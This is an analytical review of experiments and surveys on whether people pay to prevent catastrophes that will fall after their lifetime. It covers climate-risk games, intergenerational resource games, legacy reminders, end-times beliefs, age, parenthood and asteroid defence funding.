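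The dates may also have seemed unimportant because of how the experiments presented them. Wang's students, like Coleman and DeSteno's donors, each saw only one date and had nothing to compare it with. They might have paid more attention to timing if they had chosen between early and late benefits, as Sparkman's Japanese respondents did.

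## Experiments in which people give up money for those who come later

In economic games, participants keep whatever money they don't give up, so helping later generations costs them something. This is a harder test of their concern than a survey in which respondents spend the government's money. Games also show how people behave in groups, which matters because nobody can prevent a catastrophe alone.

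### The collective-risk game

In the collective-risk game, a group must reach a joint target or risk losing the money its members have kept. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original 2008 experiment. Six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the researchers spent it on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept the rest of their money. If the fund fell short, a simulated catastrophe took everyone's remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

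The target is €20 per player. If everyone pays that, each keeps €20. If nobody pays and the risk is 90%, each player has a one in ten chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Reaching the target is clearly better, yet only about half the groups managed it at that level of risk. A player does best by paying nothing while the other five cover the €120, but if several players try this, the group fails. So groups often fail to prevent a catastrophe even when it would affect them within the hour.

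### Cash tomorrow, cash in seven weeks, or trees

Jacquet and colleagues (2013) changed who would benefit from success, and when. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), players again had €40 and ten rounds, but now they always kept what they did not contribute. Each player also had a separate €45 endowment, which was safe if the group's contributions reached €120. Otherwise, the player had a 90% chance of losing it.

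Some successful groups would receive this €45 in cash the next day, and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the researchers would use it to plant oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide and provide timber for later generations.

| Reward for reaching the target | Successful groups | Average contribution per group |
|---|---|---|
| €45 each the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| €45 each after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
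| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Suppose the fund holds €108 before the last round and you expect the other five players to give €2 each. That would bring it to €118, so your own €2 decides whether it reaches €120. If the reward is cash, paying turns a 10% chance of €45 into a certainty, which adds an average of €40.50 to your payout. If the reward is tree planting, a selfish player would keep the €2, because paying gets them nothing. But paying would raise the chance of €270 worth of tree planting from 10% to 100%, so someone who valued a euro spent on trees as much as one cent in their own pocket should still pay.

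The choice is harder at the start, when a fair share costs €20 and achieves little unless the others pay too. With a cash reward, each player ends up with €65 if everyone pays a fair share, and with €44.50 on average if nobody pays anything. With trees as the reward, each player ends up with €20 if everyone pays a fair share and €40 if nobody pays.

Players whose reward was trees still gave €9.50 each on average, about half as much as those expecting cash the next day. Some may have given because the contributions funded climate advertising. The success rate fell more sharply, from 70% to zero, because groups that came close to the target still failed. The difference in success rates therefore exaggerates how much less people cared about the trees.

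### Was it the delay or the loss of the money?

When the benefits were trees instead of cash, they also came later and went mostly to other people. A player who gave nothing might therefore have been impatient or selfish, or might not have valued oak trees much.

Only the seven-week delay tests the effect of time alone. Fewer of the groups facing it succeeded, but with ten groups in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Impatience would also be an odd explanation, because even at a discount rate of 20% a year, €45 in seven weeks is worth about €44 today. Players may have doubted that they would ever collect the money, or expected the wait to discourage the rest of their group.

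A fourth version, in which successful groups earned €45 each for strangers the next day, would have separated the effect of losing the personal benefit from the effect of the delay. If those groups had failed as often as the ones playing for trees, we could conclude that the delay mattered little.

In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated two of the conditions at an Australian university, with dollars instead of euros. Nine of ten groups reached the target when the reward was cash the next day, and two of ten did when it was trees. Across both experiments, 16 of 20 groups reached the target for cash and 2 of 21 for trees, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

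The lower giving in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment is not evidence of a lifetime threshold. Players were told that the trees would store carbon for 80 years, and they were 21 on average, so most of those years would fall within their own lives. They gave less because the money went to trees, and the timing of their own deaths had little effect.

Bringing some of the harm forward does not seem to help groups either. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading...* describes a version of the game in which groups could suffer losses along the way unless they contributed enough. Many did, but they reached the final target only as often as groups that faced no such losses. This fits the framing experiments on climate change, in which describing the harm as nearer rarely led people to do more.

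### A willing majority and an empty pool

A group can fail to preserve a resource for later generations because most of its members don't care or because a few take too much. Hauser, Rand and colleagues separated these explanations in *Cooperating with the future*, using the intergenerational goods game. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

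A selfish player in this game has no reason to limit what they take, because overuse hurts only later groups, whereas in the climate game with cash rewards such a player might contribute to protect their own €45. Even so, 68% of players took 10 units or fewer. This was not enough to keep the pools full. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only 4 had refilled, and none was still full by the fourth generation.

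One greedy player can empty the pool, since four people taking 10 units and one taking 20 use up 60. If 68% of people hold back and groups of five form at random, only about 15% of groups will have no greedy member. A group with a greedy member can avoid emptying the pool only if someone else takes less than their share.

Hauser and colleagues then let players vote on how much to take, with everyone in the group receiving the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Under this rule, three players willing to hold back can overrule two who are not. If 68% of people are willing, about 81% of groups will have such a majority. The share of players proposing 10 units or fewer also rose to 88%, which raises the expected share of groups with a majority to about 99%. Most of the improvement can therefore come from the voting rule, without anyone caring more about the future.

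According to Hauser and colleagues, the rise to 88% came from people who are happy to make a sacrifice as long as others do too. A vote assures them that nobody in their generation will take more than they do. This works only when the vote binds everyone. In another version, three players' vote bound only themselves, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one.

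The vote would also have failed if most players had been selfish, because they would have voted to empty the pool. Its success is therefore good evidence that a majority wanted to leave something for the next group, at least when the whole bonus at stake was at most $1.

Under voting, pool survival fell more when people had to make a larger sacrifice than when the future became less certain. Lowering the fair share from 10 units to 6 reduced the proportion of pools that survived by about 29 percentage points, while lowering the chance of another generation from 80% to 60% reduced it by about 9 points.

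A donation resembles the game without a vote, while a tax resembles the game with a vote because it binds everyone. Low donations towards preventing a distant catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that the public would reject a tax to prevent it.

### Deciding alone

In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with visitors to a public science festival in Montpellier, but some visitors were the only member of their generation. They decided alone how much of a 60-unit pool to take. Others were in generations of three and could each take up to 20 units. In both versions, the pool refilled if the generation took 30 units or fewer, and a player who took half the maximum gave up €4.50.

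Of those deciding alone for the first generation, 98% left enough for the pool to refill. In the groups of three, 70% of people took no more than their fair share. Bayle and colleagues calculate that, if people chose independently, a group with that level of restraint would preserve the pool only about 40% of the time. Groups actually preserved it somewhat more often because some players took much less than their share, offsetting others who took too much.

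The personal cost was the same in both versions, so selfishness alone can't explain the gap. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some players expected the others to be greedy and saw no point in holding back. That would be doubt about whether a sacrifice will work (*q* in the formula), but about other people alive now rather than later governments. Other players may have told themselves that the rest of the group would save the pool, an excuse not available to someone deciding alone. The researchers did not ask players what they expected, so they can't say which belief was more common.

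The 98% figure probably overstates the public's willingness to give up money for those who come later. People who attend a science festival may care more about the environment than most, and the average payment was only €2.58.

### Paying for benefits after death

The "future generations" in the last two games were other participants in the same experiment, who came later but were alive at the same time as the people deciding what to leave them. The games show whether people will make sacrifices for strangers who can't repay them, but not whether they will do so for strangers born after they die.

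Steinke and Trautmann (2021), in *Preferences for the Far Future*, asked about benefits after death, but the payments were hypothetical. They recruited 1,201 people online and asked what share of their income they would give up to keep the environment stable. Some read that it would stay stable for the next few decades, within their own lifespan. Others read that it would stay stable for the next few centuries and that many of the benefits would come after they had died. The two groups were willing to give up similar shares.

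This is weaker evidence against a lifetime threshold than it first appears, because the second group was buying a few centuries of stability rather than a few decades. People could give much less weight to the years after their death and still offer the same amount, since there were so many more of those years. A fairer comparison would offer the same number of stable years, starting either now or after the respondent's death.

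Steinke and Trautmann also varied what people were told about others' contributions. Some were told to assume that everybody had committed to giving up the same share of income, while others were told that they did not know how much anyone else would give. This uncertainty significantly reduced willingness to pay, whether the benefits came within decades or over centuries. People were also pessimistic about how much others would contribute. As in the games, whether other people would contribute had a clearer effect than when the benefits would arrive.

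### The wish to be remembered well

People who expect to die before a catastrophe comes may still want to leave something good behind or be remembered well. Hurlstone and colleagues regard this legacy motive as largely selfish, because a legacy gives people's lives meaning and makes death less frightening. If they are right, the formula for support leaves out a kind of self-interest that does not depend on being alive when the catastrophe comes.

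A reminder might be enough to activate this motive. Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) argue that most people already accept a responsibility to future generations but rarely think about it when making everyday decisions. The researchers also consider this responsibility less politically divisive than the idea that individuals should cut their own carbon emissions.

In an online study of 312 Americans, *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked about half the participants to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The essay writers offered $3.34 on average and the others $2.31, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Given the sample size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.35 to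 $1.70.

The bonus was a lottery prize. If there was one winner among the 312, as the description suggests, offering an extra dollar cost a participant about a third of a cent on average. The people who did not write about their legacy wrote nothing at all, so the comparison can't rule out that spending six minutes describing one's better qualities might make anyone more generous, whether or not they were thinking about the future. Zaval and colleagues found that the essay strengthened people's concern about their legacy, but there was only weak evidence that this concern raised donations.

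They also report follow-up experiments in which thinking about one's legacy seemed to change behaviour only when people felt they had some control over the outcome. If that is right, appeals to legacy will have little effect on people who think prevention is hopeless.

Hurlstone and colleagues tried the idea with more money at stake. Ten more groups played the climate game for trees, but read three messages of about 250 words during the game. One reminded players that they would die and that their actions would outlive them. Another described how powerless future generations are, and a third praised the sacrifices of Allied soldiers in the Second World War and asked players to do the same for their descendants. Seven of these ten groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten that read no messages.

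That is a large effect, but it comes from 20 groups. Hurlstone and colleagues estimate the chance of a difference this large arising randomly at about 3%, while an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 7%. The groups that read the messages contributed $28 more on average, with a margin of error of about $30.

The messages mentioned legacies, but they also said that failing to protect the climate would have disastrous consequences and that ignoring future generations was unethical. Players might have responded just as well to a plain request to contribute. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group reading other persuasive messages and did not check whether players became more concerned about their legacy.

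Still, contributions were higher after all three messages, including the one about death. If people lost interest in the future whenever they remembered that they would not live to see it, the message about death should have lowered contributions.

Writing a letter to the future has had similar effects. In one randomized experiment, people who wrote one became more willing to donate to climate projects than a control group did. People who wrote an essay about climate change did too, so spending a few minutes thinking about future risks may matter more than having a particular reader in mind. Willingness to donate is also easier to change than effort. In the 63-country trial, the letter to a child raised support for climate policy but did not get people to do more work to have trees planted.

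## Surveys comparing people by expected timing, age and parenthood

Many people already have a view about when a catastrophe will come. Researchers can use surveys to check whether those who expect it in their lifetime are more willing to support prevention, and whether support depends on how many years people have left or on whether they have children who will outlive them. But people who expect an early catastrophe also tend to differ from others in religion, politics and age, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of expected timing.

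### Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime

The most direct evidence comes from Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire about the end of the world in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then used it in a survey of 1,409 Americans, having published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. The respondents included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The questionnaire measured five beliefs:

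- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Other surveys give similar figures for a slightly different belief. *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2026) reports that 29% of Americans agreed in 2023 that we are now entering the prophesied End Times. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% thought humanity was living in the end times.

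Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three "extreme actions" against it: spending 10% of US GDP, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

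People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, while those who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that five beliefs about the end of the world still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. Nearness alone could account for much less, and neither figure measures support for action.

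Some earlier research had suggested that people who expect the world to end soon care less about the future. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* notes that these results are evidence against that. They also fit the popular claim that people will do more about a disaster they expect to live to see. But there are several reasons to interpret the results cautiously.

The study randomly assigned which risk people read about, but it couldn't assign their beliefs about the end of the world. So people who expect an early end may support extreme action for some other reason, such as a general sense that things are going badly. Their answers also don't reveal when they expected the particular risk to strike. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia.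 Someone who expects Jesus to return by 2050 might have no view on when supply chains will collapse.

The extreme actions also differ greatly from a $100 tax. Ten per cent of American GDP is roughly $3 trillion a year, or about $9,000 per person, so many people willing to pay $100 would presumably refuse to pay that much. And a person can want to overthrow the government without caring much about preventing a pandemic. This might help explain why people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more supportive of extreme action, a result that puzzled the researchers. Someone who looks forward to the end of the present order may like the idea of overthrowing the government.

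Finally, "in my lifetime" covers a longer period for the young than for the old. Belief that the world would end in one's lifetime tended to decline with age, though not among evangelicals or Muslims. Suppose a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old, with an average of 36.5 and 12.5 years left, both think there is a 1% chance each year that the world will end. They should put the chance that it will end in their lifetime at about 31% and 12%. The younger person is therefore more likely to tell an interviewer that they will see it, even though the two agree about the timing.

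### When the end seems fixed

An earlier American study seems to point the other way. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, found that believers in the Second Coming of Jesus were less likely than other Americans to support policies against global warming. Respondents said how far they agreed that global warming "requires immediate government action" to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life for future generations. Belief in the Second Coming reduced the probability of strongly agreeing by more than 12%, according to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*

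Barker and Bearce argue that believers think life on earth will end on a fixed date, so protecting the planet for later generations looks futile to them. It could look futile for two reasons. If God has set the date, nobody can prevent the end itself, so *q* in the formula is zero. An early end would also make it pointless to prevent disasters that would have come later. A sea wall that will be needed in 50 years is a waste of money if the world ends in 20, even if the wall would have worked.

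The second reason depends heavily on the date. Someone who thinks the world has a 1% chance of ending each year should expect a 61% chance that anyone will be around to benefit from the wall in 50 years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, that rises to 95%, and the remaining 5% chance that no one will benefit is hardly a reason to oppose building it.

Barker and Bearce asked only whether Jesus would return "someday", and 56% of respondents said yes. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* objects that this belief has been in the Nicene Creed since 381, so the question identifies almost all orthodox Christians rather than people who expect the world to end soon. In the 2022 Pew survey, 55% of Americans believed that Jesus would return someday, but only 39% thought that we were living in the end times.

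In 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians, described in a Religion Dispatches article, how soon people expected the end seemed to matter. At a Pentecostal church whose pastor preached that the end was near, one woman said of efforts to help the environment that "you're just wasting all that money on research". People who believed in the Second Coming but did not think they were living in the last days almost always spoke of a duty to look after the earth. Most also pointed out that they still had bank accounts and sent their children to college.

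In these focus groups, people who thought the end was near seemed less willing to act, but in the survey by Billet and colleagues, such people were more willing. Both results make sense if the effect of expecting an early end depends on whether people think they can do anything about it. A disaster becomes more urgent as it approaches if it can be prevented, but if it is inevitable, there is less and less worth saving. Most people in the survey, religious or not, thought that humans would play a part in the fate of the species, so for them an early end could be a reason to act. A few focus groups can't establish whether expecting an early end reduces support among people who are sure that only God decides when it comes, so that would need to be tested directly.

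Barker and Bearce's result also has simpler explanations. The statement combined several claims, and a respondent could reject it because they distrusted the government or did not believe in global warming. Barker and Bearce tried to account for climate scepticism by controlling for distrust of the media, which is only a rough proxy. The word "catastrophic" may also have put people off. In all nine focus groups, participants thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and they rejected this because they believed the Bible foretells how the world will end.

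Religion is also closely tied to politics. In a survey reported in *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, people who believed in God were further to the right than non-believers and more likely to deny that humans cause climate change (29.5% against 16%). The two groups also differed in their distress about climate change, but this difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for political orientation.

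### Who expects climate change to threaten them

Polls about climate change ask about a particular threat rather than the end of the world. Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether global warming will pose a serious threat to them or their way of life in their lifetime. The share saying yes rose from 25% in 1997 to 31% in 2001, and has stayed above 40% since 2016. It reached a record 48% in March 2025, according to Gallup's *Record-High 48% Call Global Warming a Serious Threat*, and was 45% a year later, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

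The popular claim is about people who accept that climate change will do damage but expect to die before it does. In the 2026 poll, only 12% of Americans said the effects would begin after their lifetime. Most (61%) thought the effects had already begun, 10% expected them to begin later in their lifetime, and 14% said they would never happen. About seven in ten therefore expected to see the effects, but fewer than half expected the effects to threaten them.

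Other polls show a similar gap. In a 2021 survey by Yale and George Mason University, 55% of Americans said people in the United States were "being harmed right now" by global warming. Zhang reports that this was the first time a majority in that survey had said so. Yet YouGov found that Americans are more likely to expect climate change to harm the world than to harm them personally. About 47% expect to see catastrophic effects in their lifetime, and 46% do not.

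Expecting a threat and worrying about it are different, and surveys of Americans show no sign that the two rise and fall together. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who expected a serious threat in their lifetime rose by 4 points, but worry did not change. Over the next year, that share fell by 3 points, while the share who worried "a great deal" rose from 40% to 44%. Changes this small could be due to chance.

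People also don't need to feel threatened to support climate policy. The table combines Gallup's figures with those from a Pew survey of 3,524 adults, also from March 2026. The Pew survey is reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

| March 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Say the effects have already begun (Gallup) | 82% | 28% |
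| Expect a serious threat in their lifetime (Gallup) | 68% | 12% |
| Support more US climate policy (Pew) | 87% | 31% |

Even if everyone who expected a serious threat supported more climate policy, they would account for only 68 of the 87 percentage points of support among Democrats and 12 of the 31 among Republicans. So at least 19% of people in each party must want more climate policy without expecting climate change to threaten them seriously. This figure is approximate because the two polls questioned different people and Pew counted people who lean towards a party as members of it, but the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain.

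### How party loyalty can create a link

People who expect a serious threat in their lifetime are almost certainly more likely to support climate policy, but the figures in the table show that this would be weak evidence that the expectation causes the support. In a hypothetical country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, where expecting a threat had no effect on anyone's support, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans would support more climate policy whether or not they expected a threat in their lifetime.

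Most of the people who expect a threat would be Democrats, so 79% of that group would support more climate policy. Support would be only 46% among those who don't expect one, because most of them would be Republicans. A researcher who ignored party would find a 33-point gap and might conclude that expecting to live through the harm makes people want to prevent it, even though the example assumes that this expectation has no effect.

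Comparing people only with members of their own party would remove this false gap in the imaginary country. It would help less in the real one, because people within each party also differ. A Republican who expects a serious threat is probably more moderate than one who doesn't, and might support climate policy for that reason.

People may also form a view on policy first and then adjust their view of the threat to match. Beliefs about future harm seem to change faster than the climate does. In May 2025, 48% of Republicans told YouGov that climate change was likely to cause serious damage to the global economy, but by the following winter 29% did. The share of Democrats who expected a serious threat in their lifetime rose by 8 points to 78% in Gallup's 2025 poll, then fell to 68% a year later. People's remaining years and the scientific outlook for the coming decades hardly changed in that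 time, so news coverage and politicians' statements seem more likely explanations.

### Older people and the price of petrol

Age is a more promising way to test for self-interest because people's politics can't affect it. Older people are less exposed to harms that are decades away, so if personal exposure matters, they should be less willing to pay to prevent those harms.

Hersch and Viscusi (2006), in *The Generational Divide in Support for Environmental Policies*, used a 1999 survey of more than 14,000 people in 15 European countries and found that willingness to pay more for petrol to protect the environment declined steadily with age. An earlier version of the paper, Viscusi and Hersch (2005), *The Generational Divide in Support for Climate Change Policies*, reports that the amount people were willing to pay also declined with age.

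The older respondents differed in how worried they were about climate change, how much they thought it would affect people's health and where they got their information. Neither accounting for these differences nor controlling for socioeconomic characteristics eliminated the decline with age, so self-interest remains a possible explanation. It predicts roughly the right pattern, because the average person's remaining years also fall steadily with age.

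Andor, Schmidt and Sommer (2018) found a similar pattern in data from more than 12,000 German households, reported in *Climate Change, Population Ageing and Public Spending*. Older people were less concerned than younger people about climate change, less likely to support subsidies for renewable energy and less willing to pay for environmental policies. They were more concerned about other global challenges, so they had not lost interest in the world's problems in general, though those challenges may have seemed more immediate to them.

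Older people do care about the climate. The German Centre of Gerontology asked people over 43 how threatened they felt by the climate crisis. The average answer was just below 6 out of 10, and about a quarter chose 8 or more (Clean Energy Wire, *Concerns about climate widespread among middle-aged and older people in Germany*). In *How big is the generational divide on climate change?*, Ritchie also argues that the data contradict the popular view that older people are indifferent. Both the survey and Ritchie's argument are compatible with a modest difference in willingness to pay.

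### Is it age or generation?

If support declines with age in a single survey, the cause could also be a difference between generations. People who were 70 in 1999 were born around 1929 and reached adulthood long before climate change became a political issue. They might have been just as reluctant to pay for environmental protection at 30.

Repeating the survey years later can help separate the effects of age and birth year, but not completely. People born in 1959 were 40 in 1999 and 60 in 2019. If getting older makes people less willing to pay, this group's willingness should have fallen over those 20 years, whereas if only birth year matters, it should have stayed the same. But if climate change was also in the news much more by 2019, the coverage could have raised everyone's willingness and hidden a decline due to age. Because age always equals survey year minus birth year, no amount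 of data can separate the effects of all three without a further assumption, such as that one of them had no effect.

Andor and colleagues suggest that ageing populations may undermine climate policy in industrialised countries. That follows if people become less supportive as they get older. But if older people are less supportive because of their generation, support should rise as younger people replace them, even if the average age of voters goes up.

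In the 2026 Pew survey, nearly half of Republicans under 30 said the United States was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those over 50. This comparison at least holds party roughly constant. The gap may exist because young Republicans are thinking of the decades ahead of them, or because they grew up hearing more about climate change than their parents did.

Comparing people of the same age who expect to live for different lengths of time would avoid much of this difficulty. A healthy 65-year-old and one with severe heart disease grew up in the same decades, but only the healthy one has a good chance of living to 2050. The test would still be imperfect, because illness also affects people's finances and mood.

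### Becoming a parent

Having a child gives a person someone to care about who will probably outlive them. Barnfield found that parents and non-parents discount later benefits at about the same rate. Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, instead followed the same people before and after they became parents.

The data came from 9,500 Americans who answered a survey in 2010, 2012 and 2014. During that time, 187 of them had or adopted a first child. Gazmararian compared the change in their views with the change among similar people who remained childless. For example, if support for climate action rose by 6 points among new parents and by 2 points among the others, the estimated effect of parenthood would be 4 points. This method removes any fixed difference between people who want children and people who don't.

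Gazmararian found that becoming a parent raised the share of people who said climate change required immediate action by 4.3 percentage points, with a range of 2.6 to 6.1. The effect lasted at least two years and then began to fade. New parents had not been changing their minds before the child arrived. Gazmararian also compared them with people who were already parents, and only the new parents became more supportive, which makes it less likely that a political message aimed at parents in general caused the change.

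With only 187 new parents, 4.3 points amounts to about eight people. The survey question also gave no date or cost, so we can't tell whether they were thinking about the 2030s, when they would probably still be alive, or the 2080s, when in most cases only their children would be.

Two experiments tested whether thinking about children makes people value the future more. In one, half of 2,006 American adults read a message asking them to think about their children, or to imagine having some. The message made them 0.17 standard deviations more willing to make sacrifices for the next generation. It also increased their support for higher taxes to combat climate change. In the other, writing about their hopes for their children made parents 0.11 standard deviations more willing to give something up for later benefits.

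Gazmararian concludes that caring more about the future explains part of the rise in policy support. The larger experiment is weak evidence for this because its two questions were so alike. One asked how willing people were to give something up so that the next generation would be better off. The other asked how willing they were to pay higher taxes for climate policy if it would make the next generation better off. People who are willing to do the first are likely to be willing to do the second. The other experiment used questions that did not mention future generations and separated them with unrelated ones, but its results depend more on assumptions that nobody can check.

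These findings don't necessarily conflict with Barnfield's. His respondents had to choose one of two policies, so if parenthood makes people keener on both, their choices wouldn't change. And if the effect fades after a few years, comparing all parents with all non-parents would mostly not show it, because most parents had their first child long ago.

### Living through extreme weather

A wildfire or heatwave can give people direct experience of climate change. Gazmararian cites research by Egan and Mullin, who found that heatwaves increased belief in global warming by about 5 percentage points, but the effect of unusual temperatures disappeared within 12 days. Gazmararian and Milner found that wildfires increased support for climate action by 3 to 4 points. These effects are about as large as the effect of becoming a parent, but the temperature effect fades much sooner.

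Research that uses weather records or the locations of fires is more trustworthy than research that asks people what they experienced, because people's beliefs can affect their answers. A person who worries about climate change may be more likely to remember last winter as warm. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans told Gallup that the winter had been unusually warm, worry was at least 5 points higher than the year before. The weather could have caused these increases, but three years is limited evidence.

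National polls after major disasters give little sign of a broad change in opinion. Gallup's 2025 poll was taken about a month after the fires in southern California and a few months after Hurricane Helene flooded parts of North Carolina. In the poll, 37% of Americans said that extreme weather had affected them personally in the past two years. The share expecting a serious threat in their lifetime rose that year, almost entirely because of Democrats. Republicans and independents barely changed their minds, although many of them must have lived through the same storms.

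Even when a disaster clearly raises support, the reason may have little to do with timing. Someone whose street has burned may think climate change is nearer, but also that it is more likely, more serious, or simply real. They may also want better fire protection before next summer, which would help them even if they don't live to see 2060.

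## Asteroids: support for defence against a threat with no expected date

Americans put watching for asteroids ahead of anything else they want from NASA, even though nobody knows when a dangerous one will next hit the earth or whether anyone now alive will see it. This ranking is surprising if people neglect disasters they don't expect to witness. *Americans’ Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew survey of 10,329 adults in which 60% called watching for asteroids a top priority for the agency and another 30% called it important but a lower priority. Only 12% gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon, and 11% to Mars.

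When asteroids compete with other dangers rather than with other space projects, they come almost last.

### Ninety-seventh out of 100

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) showed 3,000 Americans pairs of dangers drawn at random from a list of 100. The list included every cause that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with possible catastrophes such as nuclear war. For some pairs, respondents chose which danger the federal government should spend more money to reduce. For others, they chose which had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the government had more responsibility to reduce. A danger's score is the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it, so the average score is always 50%.

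Asteroid collisions won 21% of the comparisons about spending, ahead of only hernias, volcanic eruptions and extraterrestrials. The table shows how asteroid collisions ranked on several questions, with two other dangers for comparison.

| Rank out of 100 | Asteroid collision | Climate change | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should get more government money | 97 | 38 | 3 |
| Harmed Americans last year | 100 | 79 | 58 |
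| Unfair to its victims | 94 | 78 | 2 |
| Government's responsibility | 83 | 28 | 2 |
| Could do great harm in a disastrous year | 85 | 61 | 12 |
| Likely to get worse | 99 | 11 | 1 |

Perceived harm only weakly predicted what people wanted the government to spend money on. When Friedman used all the scores together to predict spending priority, 10 extra points for unfairness went with about 4 extra points of priority, 10 for government responsibility with about 3.4, and 10 for harm with only about 1. On those figures, asteroids' low scores for unfairness and responsibility together account for about 17 of the 29 points by which their priority fell below the average, and their low score for harm accounts for about 5.

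These are correlations, and people may call a danger unfair because they already want money spent on it. An earlier and much smaller study, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, found instead that worry and judgements of probability largely explained people's desire for action. But Friedman's respondents knew roughly which dangers kill the most people, as their rankings closely matched the official figures, with a correlation of 0.82.

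Asteroids scored surprisingly low on government responsibility. In a follow-up survey, people tended to hold the government responsible for dangers that affect many citizens and that nobody can fight alone, and asteroids fit both criteria. Perhaps respondents thought that nothing could be done, or did not take the danger seriously. They also ranked asteroids below accidental falls for potential harm in a disastrous year, so many were presumably considering how likely an impact was rather than how much harm it could do.

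The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Pew Research Center (2023) asked people to rate each of NASA's goals separately, so they could call as many as they liked a top priority. Someone can consistently rank asteroids above Moon landings and cancer above asteroids. Friedman's comparisons show which danger respondents thought should get more money, but not how much they thought either should get, so they may still support some spending on a danger that nearly always ranks lower.

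### Dividing a disaster budget

Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,997 people in the United States and Britain in February 2023 and analysed the answers of 2,971. Respondents divided an imaginary disaster-management budget at the start of the survey and again at the end. At the start, they gave about 10.5% of the money to planetary defence, which means finding dangerous asteroids and deflecting them. At the end, they gave it an average of "3% more".

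That almost certainly means 3 percentage points, which would raise the share to about 13.5%, rather than 3% of the original share, which would raise it only to 10.8%. Individual changes typically differed from the average by about 8. If these figures were percentages of people's first answers, most people would have changed their share by less than one point, which is unlikely because people tend to pick round numbers.

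Respondents could give asteroids 10% just by splitting the money evenly among the ten hazards, so the 10.5% doesn't show that voters would spend a tenth of a real disaster budget on asteroids. The increase is also weak evidence that information raises support, because no comparison group divided the budget twice without answering questions about asteroids in between. After several minutes on the subject, respondents may have assumed that the researchers wanted a bigger number. Much of the extra money came from the share for infectious diseases, and Melamed and colleagues suggest that by 2023 some respondents may have felt that the pandemic was over.

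When asked directly about funding for planetary defence, 53% of respondents wanted to keep it at its present level, 35% wanted to raise it and 12% wanted to cut it. These answers show broad approval but not a demand for a much larger programme.

Mentioning side benefits made little difference to support for funding planetary defence. On a five-point scale, people who first read that it would help the space industry grow scored 0.08 points higher than people who read a neutral description, and those who read about its military uses scored 0.05 points higher. Neither effect was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the respondents. A text about national prestige lowered support by 0.11 points, apparently because it put off very conservative Americans. A warning that the money would come at the expense of other government programmes lowered support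 by only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. The warning may have been too vague to make anyone think of a programme they would miss.

### Launching early is not the same as an early impact

In another part of the survey, each person rated three imaginary missions to deflect an asteroid, one at a time, from 1 to 5. The missions varied at random in whether several countries took part, whether the spacecraft would ram the asteroid or carry a nuclear explosive, and whether it would launch soon after the discovery or close to impact.

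An international mission that launched early and rammed the asteroid scored 3.99 for support, where 3 is neutral. Launching late lowered the score by 0.59 points, acting alone by 0.56 and using a nuclear explosive by 0.65. If these effects add up, a mission with one unpopular feature still scores at least 3.3, and one with two scores below 3. This suggests that Melamed and colleagues are wrong to conclude that a mission needs all three preferred features to keep more supporters than opponents.

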